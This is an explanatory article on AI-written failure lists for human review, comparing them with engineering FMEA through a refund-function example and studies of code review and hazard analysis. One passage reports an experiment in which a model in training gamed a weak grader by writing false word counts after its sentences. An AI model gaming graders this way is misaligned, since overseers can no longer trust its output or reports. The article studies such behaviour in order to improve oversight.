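# Failure lists written by AI models as an aid to human review

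## Why a reviewer might want the model's own list of possible failures

A failure list is a large language model's list of ways its own output, such as code, a report or a plan, might be wrong. A reviewer receives the list with the work and decides whether the work is good enough to use. Engineers have drawn up lists like this for decades. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), for example, they go through a machine part by part and record how each part could fail and what would follow. A model can produce a similar-looking list in seconds. It is less clear whether that list serves the same purpose, which depends on how the model wrote it, what it omits and what the reviewer does after reading it.

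### More work than people can check

Most of the evidence on the reviewer's problem comes from software, where one programmer usually reads another's changes before they go into use. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) explains that this once worked because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior engineer could write it. Coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks with little supervision, now write code faster than a senior engineer can read it.

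*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines of code per change at Meta grew by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer by 51%. If both figures describe the same body of work, each developer now submits about three times as much code as a year earlier. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed some 700 companies and found that coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30%, with no detectable rise in finished work. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found a similar gap in data on more than 100,000 developers, where the most autonomous tools were associated with a cumulative 180% rise in saved code changes but only 30% more software releases.

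Volume is only part of the difficulty. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft survey of 2,590 developers. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. About 40% said that subtly incorrect code had become more common since AI began helping to write it, while 26% said it had become rarer. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem in an email product but damaged the way people normally view their mail. The team noticed the damage only after merging the fix.

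These are developers' impressions, and AI may not be the only cause of hastier reviews. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers in projects that had adopted agents with 228 in projects that had not. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups.

In the survey, 49% of respondents also said that authors who cannot explain their own change had become more common, while 26% said they had become rarer. A reviewer could once ask a colleague which part of the code they were least sure of. If the colleague has merely passed on a model's output, the reviewer has to get that information from the model.

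### Why a named suspicion is easier to check

A model's own list of possible failures can save a reviewer the work of searching for them. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) starts from the premise that verifying a bug is easier than finding one, and one of its test tasks shows why. The model is given a logical formula with many clauses and must assign true or false to each letter so that every clause comes out true. A person has to check every clause to confirm that an answer is right, but can confirm that it is wrong with one check if a critique names a clause that comes out false. People reviewing ordinary text summaries found about 50% more flaws when they were given the model's critiques.

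An experiment at OpenAI suggests that a model's own account of its failures helps even a poor checker. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write letters in which each sentence had a prescribed number of words. A weaker model that was bad at counting graded the letters. The model in training learned to write "(12)" after a sentence of some other length, which the grader often accepted, so the grader became worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same grader also judged the model's confessions, a second output in which the model states where its answer fell short. OpenAI rewards this output only for honesty. Accuracy on the confessions rose to nearly 100%. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that a miscount is easy to check once someone has pointed it out.

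Reviewers save effort only on faults that somebody names. They can show that an answer is wrong by confirming one false clause, but it may still be wrong after they have ruled out five suspected faults.

### The refund function

For example, a company might sell a monthly subscription and refund the unused days when a customer cancels partway through a billing period. It asks a model to write a function, a short piece of code, that calculates the refund. The function takes the monthly price, the start date of the billing period and the cancellation date. It counts the days left in the period, divides by 30, multiplies by the price and rounds to the nearest hundredth. If the customer cancels after the period has ended, it returns zero.

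Suppose that this function has six faults:

- It divides by 30 in every month. A customer who pays $31 for January and has 21 days left should get $21.00 but gets $21.70.
- It uses the list price and ignores discounts. A customer who paid $15 for a $30 month and cancels with 20 of the 30 days left gets $20 instead of $10.
- It reads the date from a server in London. For a customer in Hawaii who cancels on the evening of the 10th, the server's date is already the 11th, and the customer loses a day's refund.
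- It rounds to hundredths in every currency, including the yen, which has no smaller unit in use.
- It finds the end of the period by moving to the same day of the next month. For a period that begins on 31 January it looks for 31 February and stops with an error.
- It does not check for a cancellation dated before the period began, and in that case returns more than the full price.

Each entry describes a failure mode, a specific way in which a part, a step or a piece of work can be wrong or stop doing its job. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the term as the "manner in which failure occurs" and gives the example of a software timer that runs out too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) treats two incidents as the same mode if the same specific mechanism would detect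 or prevent both. By this test, the fixed divisor of 30 is one failure mode even though it makes refunds too large in January and too small in February, because dividing by the true length of the month fixes both. That change doesn't fix the error for the customer with the discount, so that error is a separate mode. Counting what a list found or missed requires some rule of this kind, since otherwise a model could lengthen its list by describing one fault five times.

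A hazard analysis is a systematic search, made in advance, for the ways a system could cause harm. The FAA (2000), the US aviation regulator, notes in its safety handbook that a hazard is the potential for an accident, not the accident itself. Before the refund function was released, an analyst would ask how each step might go wrong and who would lose money as a result. Failure lists most resemble the kind of hazard analysis called FMEA. NASA describes it as a procedure that analyzes each credible failure mode of each item, determines its effect on the whole system and classifies it by severity. A failure list usually has no such procedure behind it. The model may have gone through the function step by step, or it may have listed the first failures it generated.

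### Forecast, report or general warning

Failure lists that look alike can rest on very different evidence. A model can write its list before doing the work, as a forecast, or after examining the finished work, as a report. It can also list warnings that would suit any work of the same type. The table shows how one concern, the length of the month, appears in each kind of list.

| Kind of item | Wording for the refund function | What the reviewer can do with it |
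|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "Months differ in length, so the day count may go wrong." | Inspect the day count, which may or may not contain the fault |
| Report | "The function divides by 30, so refunds in a 31-day month are too large." | Run the function on a January date and compare the result with the right amount |
| General warning | "Date calculations are error-prone. Test edge cases." | Little that the reviewer would not have done anyway |

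Forecasting failures leaves time to change course. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, built an agent that examines its plan for errors before carrying it out, because some actions, such as deleting a file, cannot be undone. They warn that such criticism can become speculative without guidance, so their agent checks its plans against three kinds of planning error drawn from earlier runs, such as a poor choice of tools. Another method is the pre-mortem, in which one imagines that the effort has already failed and works backwards to the cause. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt that applies this method to predictions by asking the model to suppose that the consensus turned out badly wrong and identify the assumption that proved false. A model asked to imagine a month of complaints about refunds might well think of discounts without having looked at the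 code.

Confessions are a kind of report. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, the model writes its confession after the main answer, and training does not penalize it for anything it admits there. A report makes a claim about a particular object, so a reviewer can check whether it is true, but that does not make it reliable. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* that models answer questions about their own behaviour with only limited accuracy. Confessions also follow a fixed structure, and Barak and colleagues concede that a model may answer every question honestly without mentioning a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

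General warnings are the hardest to mark wrong because they apply to almost any code, which also means they carry little information. A reviewer can recognise one by checking whether it would fit a different function equally well. If "test edge cases" would fit a function that calculates postage, it contains no evidence specific to the refund function under review. It may still remind a tired reviewer of something to check, as a printed checklist would.

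### Precision, recall and anchoring

Precision and recall measure how well a list matches the faults in the work. Precision is the share of items on the list that are real faults. Recall is the share of real faults that appear on the list.

Suppose the model lists two possible faults in the refund function, the fixed divisor and the rounding of yen. Both are real, so precision is 2 out of 2, or 100%. The function has six faults, so recall is 2 out of 6, or 33%. A reviewer who checks the list will find that both items are real and may come to trust it, while the other four faults go into use. Now suppose the model lists twelve items, five of them real. Precision drops to 42% and recall rises to 83%. The reviewer has to investigate seven false alarms, but the list leaves out only one fault.

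The reviewer can work out the list's precision by checking each item. Recall also depends on the total number of real faults, which a reviewer who needs the list is unlikely to know.

Longer lists tend to gain recall at the expense of precision. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an OpenAI study of models that criticise code, notes that long critiques covering many points usually score higher on measures similar to recall. For that reason the people grading the critiques also recorded whether each one contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. When OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use, it gave up some recall for precision, on the grounds that people stop using a noisy tool. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, express the value of showing one finding as

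p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

where p is the probability that the finding is correct, S the cost saved by catching the fault, V the cost of checking and F the further damage done by a false alarm. Take S as 60 minutes, V as 5 and F as 10. An item is then worth showing if its chance of being right exceeds about 21%, and the twelve-item list, at 42%, gains the reviewer about 14 minutes per item. If each check takes 30 minutes instead of 5, the same list loses about 11 minutes per item. Wording matters here, because an item that names the line and a date to test costs far less to check than a vague one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the general argument that people will verify what a model produces if it comes as explicit claims, with evidence and stated limits, and that without these the cost of checking is often too high.

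The formula covers the items a reviewer sees, but not how the list affects the search for other faults, and that effect can be harmful. Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on later judgement. With a failure list, it means searching mainly where the list points. Suppose a reviewer working alone would find three of the six faults: the fixed divisor, the ignored discount and the error for periods that begin on 31 January. If the reviewer gets the two-item list and still searches as before, the total rises to four, because the list adds the yen fault. If the reviewer only confirms the two items and stops, the total falls to two, fewer than with no list, even though both items were correct.

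### Four questions about any failure list

Whether a list helps the person who receives it comes down to four questions.

1. Is it accurate? The items should describe things that are wrong, and a reviewer should be able to confirm them. An item claiming that the refund function ignores leap years wastes time if the function counts the days of February correctly.

2. Is it complete? This is the question of recall, and the one that a reviewer is least able to answer by reading the list.

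3. Does it cover the faults still present in the delivered work? The code may change after the model writes the list. A model might foresee a negative refund for late cancellations and then add the line that returns zero, which leaves the reviewer checking a problem that no longer exists. It might also foresee trouble with the length of months and divide by 30 all the same. Or it might repair the divisor and introduce a new mistake that an earlier list could not contain.

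4. Does the reviewer still search beyond it? Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk even for their own high-precision tool, because teams could start to treat a review that raises no objections as a guarantee of safety. A short, correct failure list invites the same mistake.

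## How failure mode and effects analysis works, and how reliable it is

Engineers using FMEA search for faults in a fixed order and write the results on a worksheet that other people can check. The method cannot show how many faults their list leaves out.

### Origins and current standards

The US military developed the method in the 1940s and first described it formally in 1949, in procedure MIL-P-1629, according to *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional association. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide from a US Department of Defense information centre, instead credits NASA, which did not exist until 1958. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, notes that some authors say Ford created the method in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before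 then.

The best-known military version is the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). "Criticality" refers to an added step that ranks the failures by importance. The standard applied to equipment and expressly excluded software. The Department of Defense withdrew it in 1998, but engineers still borrow its definitions.

The current international standard, IEC 60812, dates from 2018. Its British edition, BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers hardware, software and processes that include human action. Its worked examples include a coffee-maker, ordering a drug from a pharmacy, and the software of a blood sugar calculator. Car makers have their own handbook. AIAG (2019), an American car-industry association, wrote it with its German counterpart, the VDA, to replace the separate manuals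 that suppliers in America and Europe had been using.

### The procedure

Suppose that a bicycle maker wants to analyse a front brake. The team first decides which parts to examine, in what conditions of use, and what counts as a failure. The Department of Defense required contractors to define failure in terms of performance and allowable limits, preferably before the analysis began. The bicycle team might count the brake as failed if it can't stop a loaded bicycle from 25 km/h within eight metres on a dry road. Without such a limit, people can disagree about whether a weak brake has failed.

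The company also has to choose who does the analysis. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), an outline of the car makers' handbook by the German association's quality centre, describes FMEA as a team method and recommends involving customers, suppliers and other departments early. The bicycle maker might bring together the designer, someone from the assembly line and a mechanic who repairs old bicycles, since the mechanic has seen failures that never appear on new ones. The Reliability Analysis Center, however, allowed a single design engineer or an outside evaluator to do the work, provided that person understood the system thoroughly.

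Next the team maps the system. It divides the brake into lever, cable, arms and pads, and writes down what each is supposed to do. For a process such as giving a drug, it maps steps instead of parts. Engineers can start from a parts list and drawings and work upwards, which the Reliability Analysis Center calls the hardware approach. If nobody has chosen the parts yet, the engineers start from the functions and redo the analysis as the design matures.

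The team then goes through the map and asks how each function could fail. *FMEA*, a quick-reference guide by Moore, Weber and colleagues (1997), gives four prompts: full loss of the function, partial loss, intermittent loss and excess. The cable's function is to carry the lever's pull to the brake arms. It might snap and carry nothing, stretch and carry too little, stick only on some days, or keep pulling after the rider lets go.

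For each failure mode, the team must record causes and effects, keeping all three distinct. The snapped cable is the failure mode, rust is a cause, and the collision is an effect. Engineers usually trace effects from the part to the larger assembly, then to the whole product and its user. They also write down how anyone would notice the failure and what already guards against it.

Finally, the team scores each failure, decides what to do about the worst ones and assigns someone to do it. AIAG (2020) states in its corrections to the handbook that the risk of failure does not change if the team takes no action. The Department of Defense had already written in 1980 that the greatest criticism of the method was probably its limited use in improving designs, and blamed analysts who worked too late or in isolation from the designers.

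An FMEA also goes out of date, so engineers have to repeat it for any section they redesign, and they should add failures that turn up in use. VDA QMC recommends keeping a baseline FMEA, which records lessons from earlier products and serves as the starting point for each new project.

### One row of a worksheet

The snapped cable might produce the following row, set out here from top to bottom.

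| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | Front brake cable |
| Function | Carry the pull of the lever to the brake arms |
| Failure mode | Cable snaps when the rider pulls the lever |
| Cause | Water enters at the lever; strands rust and fray where the cable bends |
| Local effect | Lever moves freely and the brake arms stay open |
| End effect | Rider has only the rear brake and may collide with something |
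| Existing control | Mechanic inspects the visible cable at the yearly service |
| Severity | 9 |
| Occurrence | 4 |
| Detectability | 7 |
| Risk priority number | 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 |
| Action | Fit a stainless steel cable; add an opening in the lever housing so that the bend is visible |
| Scores after the action | 9 × 3 × 3 = 81 |

Each score runs from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the outcome would be, and occurrence measures how often the failure happens. A high detectability score means that people are unlikely to notice the failure in time, which confuses many newcomers. This cable gets a 7 for detectability because the frayed strands sit inside the lever housing, where the mechanic does not look.

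The action lowers two of the scores but leaves severity at 9, because a snapped steel cable is as dangerous as a snapped ordinary one. Moore and colleagues note that severity usually stays the same unless the team eliminates the failure mode.

The row records why the existing inspection would miss the damage, which a general warning that brake cables may break would leave out. A reviewer can also disagree with one entry, such as the occurrence score, without rejecting the rest.

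### Why the risk priority number misleads

The risk priority number, or RPN, is the product of the three scores:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability

Teams have traditionally worked through the failures they list in order of risk priority number (RPN), highest first. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) rejects the RPN calculation as mathematically flawed, drawing on an earlier critique by the engineer J. B. Bowles.

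Their main objection is that the scores are ordinal, meaning that they show the order of items but not how far apart they are. On the occurrence scale, the resulting distortion can be large. In the older AIAG version reproduced in iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference*, a score of 8 stands for a failure in 1 case out of 8, and a score of 4 for 1 in 2,000. The first failure is 250 times as common as the second, but its RPN is only twice as high if the other scores are equal. The steps are also uneven. Moving from 10 to 9 lowers the failure rate from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3, while moving from 2 to 1 makes the failure ten times rarer.

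The products are also unevenly spaced. Three scores from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways, but they yield only 120 different RPNs. Twenty-four combinations give 60, while no RPN is a multiple of 11 or falls between 900 and 1,000. The gap between two RPNs therefore has no clear meaning.

Small changes in one score can then reorder the list. Take two failures:

- Severity 3, occurrence 8, detectability 8, which gives 192.
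- Severity 8, occurrence 3, detectability 8, which also gives 192.

On the severity scale in Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a 3 is a slight annoyance to the customer, and an 8 might be a product that does not work. If the annoyance scores 8 for occurrence, the serious failure scores 3, and both score 8 for detection, multiplying the three scores gives 192 for each failure. Raising each severity by one point brings the annoyance to 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 and the serious failure to 9 × 3 × 8 = 216. An extra point of severity adds the product of the other two scores, so it counts for more when the failure is common, however mild it is.

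Two failures with the same RPN may also differ greatly in the harm they can do. Quality Digest (2020) compares a fault with scores of 10, 8 and 3 to one with scores of 3, 8 and 10, both of which have an RPN of 240. Inspectors will catch most cases of the first fault, but those they miss can kill the customer, while the second can cause only a minor annoyance. Older practice handled this with a separate rule that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention regardless of its RPN.

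Multiplication is perfectly sound when the numbers measure real quantities. The military method had a version of this kind, which the Reliability Analysis Center writes as

C = β × α × λ × t

where λ is how often the part fails, α the share of those failures that take this particular form, β the probability that such a failure loses the mission and t the hours of use. In the guide's example, a transistor fails 0.12345 times per million hours, and 57% of its failures are excessive leakage of current. That makes about 0.07 leakage failures per million hours. If half of them would end a mission of 1,000 hours, C is about 35 in a million, and a part with twice that figure really is twice as likely to cause a loss. But engineers can do this only with failure records for many similar parts. Nobody has such records for a refund function that a model wrote a minute ago.

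The 2019 handbook drops the RPN. The team still gives the three scores, but looks up the combination in a table that returns an action priority of high, medium or low. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detectability. According to Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, the documentation of a software tool for FMEA, when the priority is high the team must either recommend an action or record why the existing controls are good enough. SAE International's *J1739_202101* (2021), an engineering society's own FMEA standard, also introduced action priorities. The IEC standard changed less. Its 2018 edition added both other ways of calculating an RPN and a method based on a grid of criticality levels.

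A lookup table uses only the order of the scores, so it avoids the faulty arithmetic. It doesn't correct scores that people guess badly, and it can rank only the failures that somebody has written down.

### Two hospital teams and the same two drugs

The best test of whether an FMEA finds the right failures comes from two large teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. Shebl and colleagues recruited a team in each hospital to analyse how staff prescribe and give the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin and monitor their levels in patients' blood. They invited 70 people, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and laboratory staff, and 14 took part. Both teams followed the standard steps.

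In a 2009 paper, the researchers first compared the teams with each other. The two maps matched well, and both divided the process into five main steps, from the decision to start the drug to the decision to stop or continue it. Each team then named 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Together the teams named 83 different failures, so each found about 60% of the combined list. Statisticians can use the size of such an overlap to estimate how many failures both teams missed. The teams' scores differed so much that the hospitals would have set different priorities.

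Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, as two hospitals can have different weaknesses. But the trust, the drugs and the main steps were the same. A hospital that commissioned only one of these analyses would have had no sign that another team would produce a largely different list.

For the 2012 paper, the researchers compared the failures the teams had listed with incidents that staff had reported to the trust between January 2006 and January 2009. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had listed. Neither team had listed omitted doses, which accounted for seven of the other incidents, or prescribers recording the wrong route for a drug, which accounted for the remaining two.

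If the reported incidents are treated as the real faults, the teams' recall was 59%. This figure depends on how one counts, because the nine missed incidents belong to only two failure modes. One extra row for omitted doses would have raised recall to 20 out of 22, or 91%. That row should not have been hard to find, because the first of Moore and colleagues' prompts, full loss of function, suggests it when applied to the step "give the antibiotic".

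Twenty-two incidents is also a small sample. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which a reporting system caught only about 6% of the harmful events found by a systematic search of patients' records. If staff report missed doses more readily than other mistakes, the teams may have covered the full range of errors better than the 59% figure suggests. But they may also have missed failures that nobody reported.

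The researchers showed the results of the analysis to the 56 people who had been invited but had not taken part. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One was content with the analysis and another questioned the evidence behind the scoring scales. The third pointed out that it had missed important failures in checking for allergies and in recording the patient's weight and age.

The teams' scores matched the incident reports no better than their coverage did. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams also gave most failures a severity between 5 and 7, while the reports recorded no harm or minor harm. The severity comparison is a little unfair to the teams, because someone who reports an incident knows how it ended, while a team has to imagine how it could end. The Department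 of Defense defined severity by the worst potential consequence, so the method may call for scores above the usual outcome. Underreporting could explain part of the difference in frequency.

Shebl and colleagues nevertheless defend FMEA as a way for people from different professions to understand a process together. One of them spent two weeks following pharmacists around the wards, and the main steps she recorded matched the teams' maps. The researchers would keep the meeting but rely much less on the numbers, because a team focused on lowering its RPNs can forget about the patients. They also recommend that teams consult audits and incident reports instead of relying on their own experience, and that hospitals never use FMEA as their only safeguard. They admit that collecting objective data on every possible failure would take away the simplicity that makes the method attractive.

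The study covers one process in one trust, so its percentages may not apply to car parts or software. It does suggest that a model's failure list should not have to be complete to be judged useful, since trained professionals with a map of the process left out the most commonly reported failure.

### What a model's list lacks by default

If a reviewer only asks a model how its work might be wrong, the model may list causes, effects and even severity scores, as in an FMEA, without following most of the procedure.

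A single model usually writes the list, often the same one that wrote the code. In the subscription company, a support agent would know that many customers pay a discounted price, and an accountant in Tokyo would see at once that a refund in yen cannot have decimals. The model may have general information about discounts and currencies, but it has no information about how this company charges its customers unless someone has provided it. Asking the model to answer "as an accountant" does not provide it.

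The list also comes without a map of the steps, which makes its gaps hard to see. Suppose the reviewer draws one for the refund function: read the cancellation date, find the end of the period, count the days left, divide by 30, multiply by the price, round. The two-item list from the earlier example named the fixed divisor and the rounding of yen, which covers only two of the six steps. Each of the other four contains one of the missing faults: the date comes from a server in London, the search for 31 February stops with an error, the day count accepts a cancellation from before the period began, and the price ignores discounts. A map will not always expose gaps this clearly, because a step with one listed failure may have others. The hospital teams had nearly the same map and still named different failures. But the reviewer can at least see from an empty row that nobody has examined that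 step. Researchers have had models fill in full FMEA worksheets, which restores this part of the method.

If a customer in Hawaii complains about losing a day's refund, an engineering team can add the failure to its worksheet and carry it into the baseline for the next product. People don't normally revise an AI model's failure list this way, and the list tends to drop out of use once the reviewer has accepted the work. The next time the company asks for a function that handles dates, the model starts without the complaint from Hawaii unless a person or a program puts it in the prompt.

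Human teams can neglect this step too. The incident reports in the hospital study ran to January 2009, and the researchers recruited the teams in 2009, so the reports of omitted doses were probably already in the trust's database when the teams listed what could go wrong.

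## How a model writes a failure list, and how it compares with experts' work

The simplest way to get a failure list is to give a model the refund function and ask what could be wrong with it. Other methods add a set of error types, records of past failures, a request for several answers instead of one, or a form for the model to fill in. Each addition fixes one weakness of the plain request but leaves others.

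### Free listing

In free listing, the model receives the work and an open question, and returns however many items it generates. The method needs no preparation and can turn up faults that nobody had a category for. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, a note from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, warns that the answers often have an inconsistent structure and are hard to trace. One run on the refund function might produce five short warnings, and the next a table sorted by severity. If an item appears only in the first run, the reviewer can't tell whether the model generated and dropped it in the second run or never generated it.

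Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. In 38 of them, the researchers relied mainly on the wording of the prompt. Models produced useful candidates quickly, but they often missed rare hazards, repeated themselves, wrote generic entries and left their assumptions unstated. The reviewers consider prompting good enough for early ideas but not as the only support for regulated safety work.

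A model given an open question may also answer a different one. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA*, a 2024 talk on a hazard-analysis method developed at MIT, the presenter uploaded the method's handbook to ChatGPT and asked for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. The handbook defines a hazard as a dangerous state of the whole system, but none of the hazards ChatGPT listed met that definition. It listed malfunctions of individual parts, such as the thermal control.

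### A supplied list of error types

A reviewer can narrow the question by giving the model a checklist of error types to look for. The model then reports on each type, even if it found nothing. For the refund function, the checklist might contain time zones, lengths of months, currencies and repeated requests. The first three types would direct the model to four of the six faults: the London date, the fixed divisor, the search for 31 February and the rounding of yen. The ignored discount and the cancellation dated before the period began fit none of the four types, so a model could complete the checklist and still miss both.

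The person who writes the checklist of failure types decides much of what the model will find. General types, such as the loss of a function or an excess of it, apply to almost any step but don't point to a particular danger. Types drawn from past mistakes fit the work better but cover less of it.

A checklist also gives kinds of error but not where to look for them. A model asked about wrong values may find one in the rounding and move on without checking the dates. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) addresses this by combining the checklist with a list of actions. For each action, such as a data scientist modifying a language model that other software depends on, the model considers whether the action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or cut short. The researchers found models effective at this, but they base this on their own worked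 example and don't report how much the models missed.

### Past incidents and documents

Unlike a checklist, retrieval can supply some of the facts about the company that the model lacks. A program searches a collection of earlier analyses, incident reports or manuals for the entries most similar to the current job and adds them to the prompt.

*Structured Document Generation for Industrial Equipment* (Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at IBM that drafts FMEAs for industrial machines, using a library of more than 700 written by experts. The user enters a type of equipment, such as an electrical submersible pump, and the tool fetches the FMEAs for the most similar equipment. The user removes any that don't fit, and the model drafts the new FMEA one step at a time for an expert to correct.

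The researchers tested the first of these steps, listing the components that can fail, on 71 machines. Llama 3, an open model from 2024, named 17.6% of the components on the experts' lists when it had no examples. With 15 retrieved examples, it named 60.5%, and its precision rose from 16.5% to 56.9%.

These scores are for lists of parts, not failure modes. Some of the gain probably comes from the examples showing the model how the company's experts divide a machine and name its parts, since the answer key follows the same conventions. Listing the parts still matters a great deal, because if the list leaves out a component, the later steps will leave out every way that component can fail.

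*An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) tested the likely benefit of retrieval more directly. A model wrote reports on engine faults with and without FMEA entries in the prompt. Without the entries, the reports covered 34.3% of the chains of cause and effect that the researchers looked for. With them, coverage rose to 70.6%, and the rate of unsupported statements fell by about a fifth. Improvement was to be expected, because the chains come from FMEA. It is more surprising that the reports still left out nearly 30% of the chains.

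The collection can consist of source documents instead of finished analyses. *From Documents to Database* (Kabakci-Zorlu, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later IBM system that builds an FMEA from the user's own technical documents. The subscription company could supply its terms of service, price list and customer complaints. The complaint from Hawaii might then reach the next model that writes a function involving dates.

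A record of a past failure reaches the model only if the search finds it. *Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines* (2025) points out that retrieval mostly matches on general similarity of language, so it can miss differences between manufacturing processes and the order in which they run. If a refund program reads the date from a server in London, a search for "subscription refund" might return an old complaint about slow bank transfers but miss a report that a hotel in Honolulu charged guests for an extra night because its program also read the date from a London server. Search also can't return records of failures that have never happened.

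### Pooling several lists

Two runs rarely give the same list, so a reviewer can ask one model several times, or several models, and merge the results. The IBM tool groups items that mean nearly the same thing and keeps a group only if it appears often enough across the answers.

Suppose three runs on the refund function produce three lists. All three include the fixed divisor, two include the rounding of yen, one includes the error for 31 January, and one contains a false claim that the function ignores leap years. If the reviewer keeps everything, the merged list has four items, three of them real, so precision is 75% and recall is 50%. If the reviewer keeps only items that appear on at least two lists, two remain, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 33%.

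Lynch and colleagues found the same trade-off. Keeping every group raised recall to 66.9%, from 60.5% for the best single answer, while other settings brought precision as high as 91%. A strict threshold relies on agreement as evidence that an item is true, but an item may also be rare because the fault is hard to see. The error for 31 January appeared on only one list, but it is worth keeping because it takes only a minute to test.

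Merging failure lists adds less when they all have the same gaps. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared the limitations that models and experts named in research papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to choose the same limitations, whereas the experts chose different, complementary ones. Three models may therefore add less to a merged list than three experts would.

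*Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), a study of usability defects (features that make software hard to use), is more encouraging. Human inspectors found 56.7% of the defects, Gemini 43.3% and ChatGPT 40.9%. The best pair, the inspectors and Gemini, found 84.3% together, so only about 16% of the defects were on both of their lists. The two models combined beat the inspectors on a measure that balances precision and recall, although they raised more false alarms.

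### Slots created by software

With all of these methods, the model can still leave out a combination of step and failure type without anyone noticing. A fixed procedure makes such omissions visible by creating a blank slot for every combination, which the model must fill or mark as not applicable.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a system of this kind around Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA treats a system as a set of controllers, such as a driver or a braking computer, that issue control actions, such as "apply the brakes". Analysts use it to look for accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that, for each action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller does not provide it, provides it wrongly, provides it at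 the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for the wrong length of time.

The user starts by writing a short description of the system and its likely control actions. The model then proposes the losses to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them, and a map showing which controller issues which actions. From there, ordinary software takes over the structure of the analysis. It goes through the map and creates one slot for every controller, action and type of unsafe action. For a braking computer and the action "apply the brakes", the model might fill the four slots as follows:

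- The computer does not brake when a pedestrian steps into the road.
- It brakes on an empty motorway with a lorry close behind.
- It brakes too late to avoid the car in front.
- It releases the brakes before the car has stopped.

For each unsafe action, the software opens another slot, which the model fills with a rule that would prevent the action. Eight automatic checks then look for problems such as vague wording, missing confidence levels and references to standards that may not exist. If they find errors, the system won't produce a PDF or send an email unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the checks.

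This design stops the model from silently skipping any of the four types of unsafe action. If the model rules one out, it has to give a reason, which a reviewer can dispute.

But the analysis is complete only for the actions on the map, and the model draws the map itself. Tetteh and colleagues used their own tool as the system to analyze and gave four models the same description of it. GPT-4o's analysis had 48 slots and Claude Sonnet 4's had 248. At four slots per action, GPT-4o had found 12 actions and Claude had found 62. Some of the extra actions may be finer divisions of the same work, so Claude didn't necessarily cover five times as much. But any action missing from GPT-4o's map had no slots at all, and the finished worksheet wouldn't show that it was missing.

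Models also differ in how often they mark a slot as not applicable. GPT-4o mini had 48 slots too but wrote only 25 preventive rules, which suggests that it marked nearly half of the slots this way. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 241 rules for its 248 slots.

The label "not applicable" can be misleading. When another model, DeepSeek-V3, gave answers that broke off halfway in eight slots, the software marked those slots as not applicable and logged the problem. This is better than crashing or dropping the slots, but a reviewer who reads only the worksheet might think the model had considered those cases and ruled them out.

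### Twenty slots for the refund function

The refund function is simple enough for a reviewer to set up the slots in a spreadsheet. The reviewer lists the steps and the guide words, which are short prompts that each name a way for a step to go wrong. The steps are to read the dates, count the unused days, compute the customer's share of the price, round it and pay it. The function performs the first four steps, and the program that calls it makes the payment. The guide words are "omitted", "wrong value", "wrong order" and "done twice". Pairing each of the five steps with each of the four guide words gives 20 slots.

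All six known faults fit in this grid. The London date belongs under "read dates, wrong value" and the rounding of yen under "round, wrong value". The failed search for 31 February belongs under "count unused days, omitted", because the function stops before it has a count. A cancellation dated before the period began belongs under "count unused days, wrong value".

The other two faults, the fixed divisor and the ignored discount, belong in the same slot because both give a wrong value when the function computes the share. A model that writes down the divisor has filled the slot and may go on to the next one without listing the discount, so the form should require every failure that fits.

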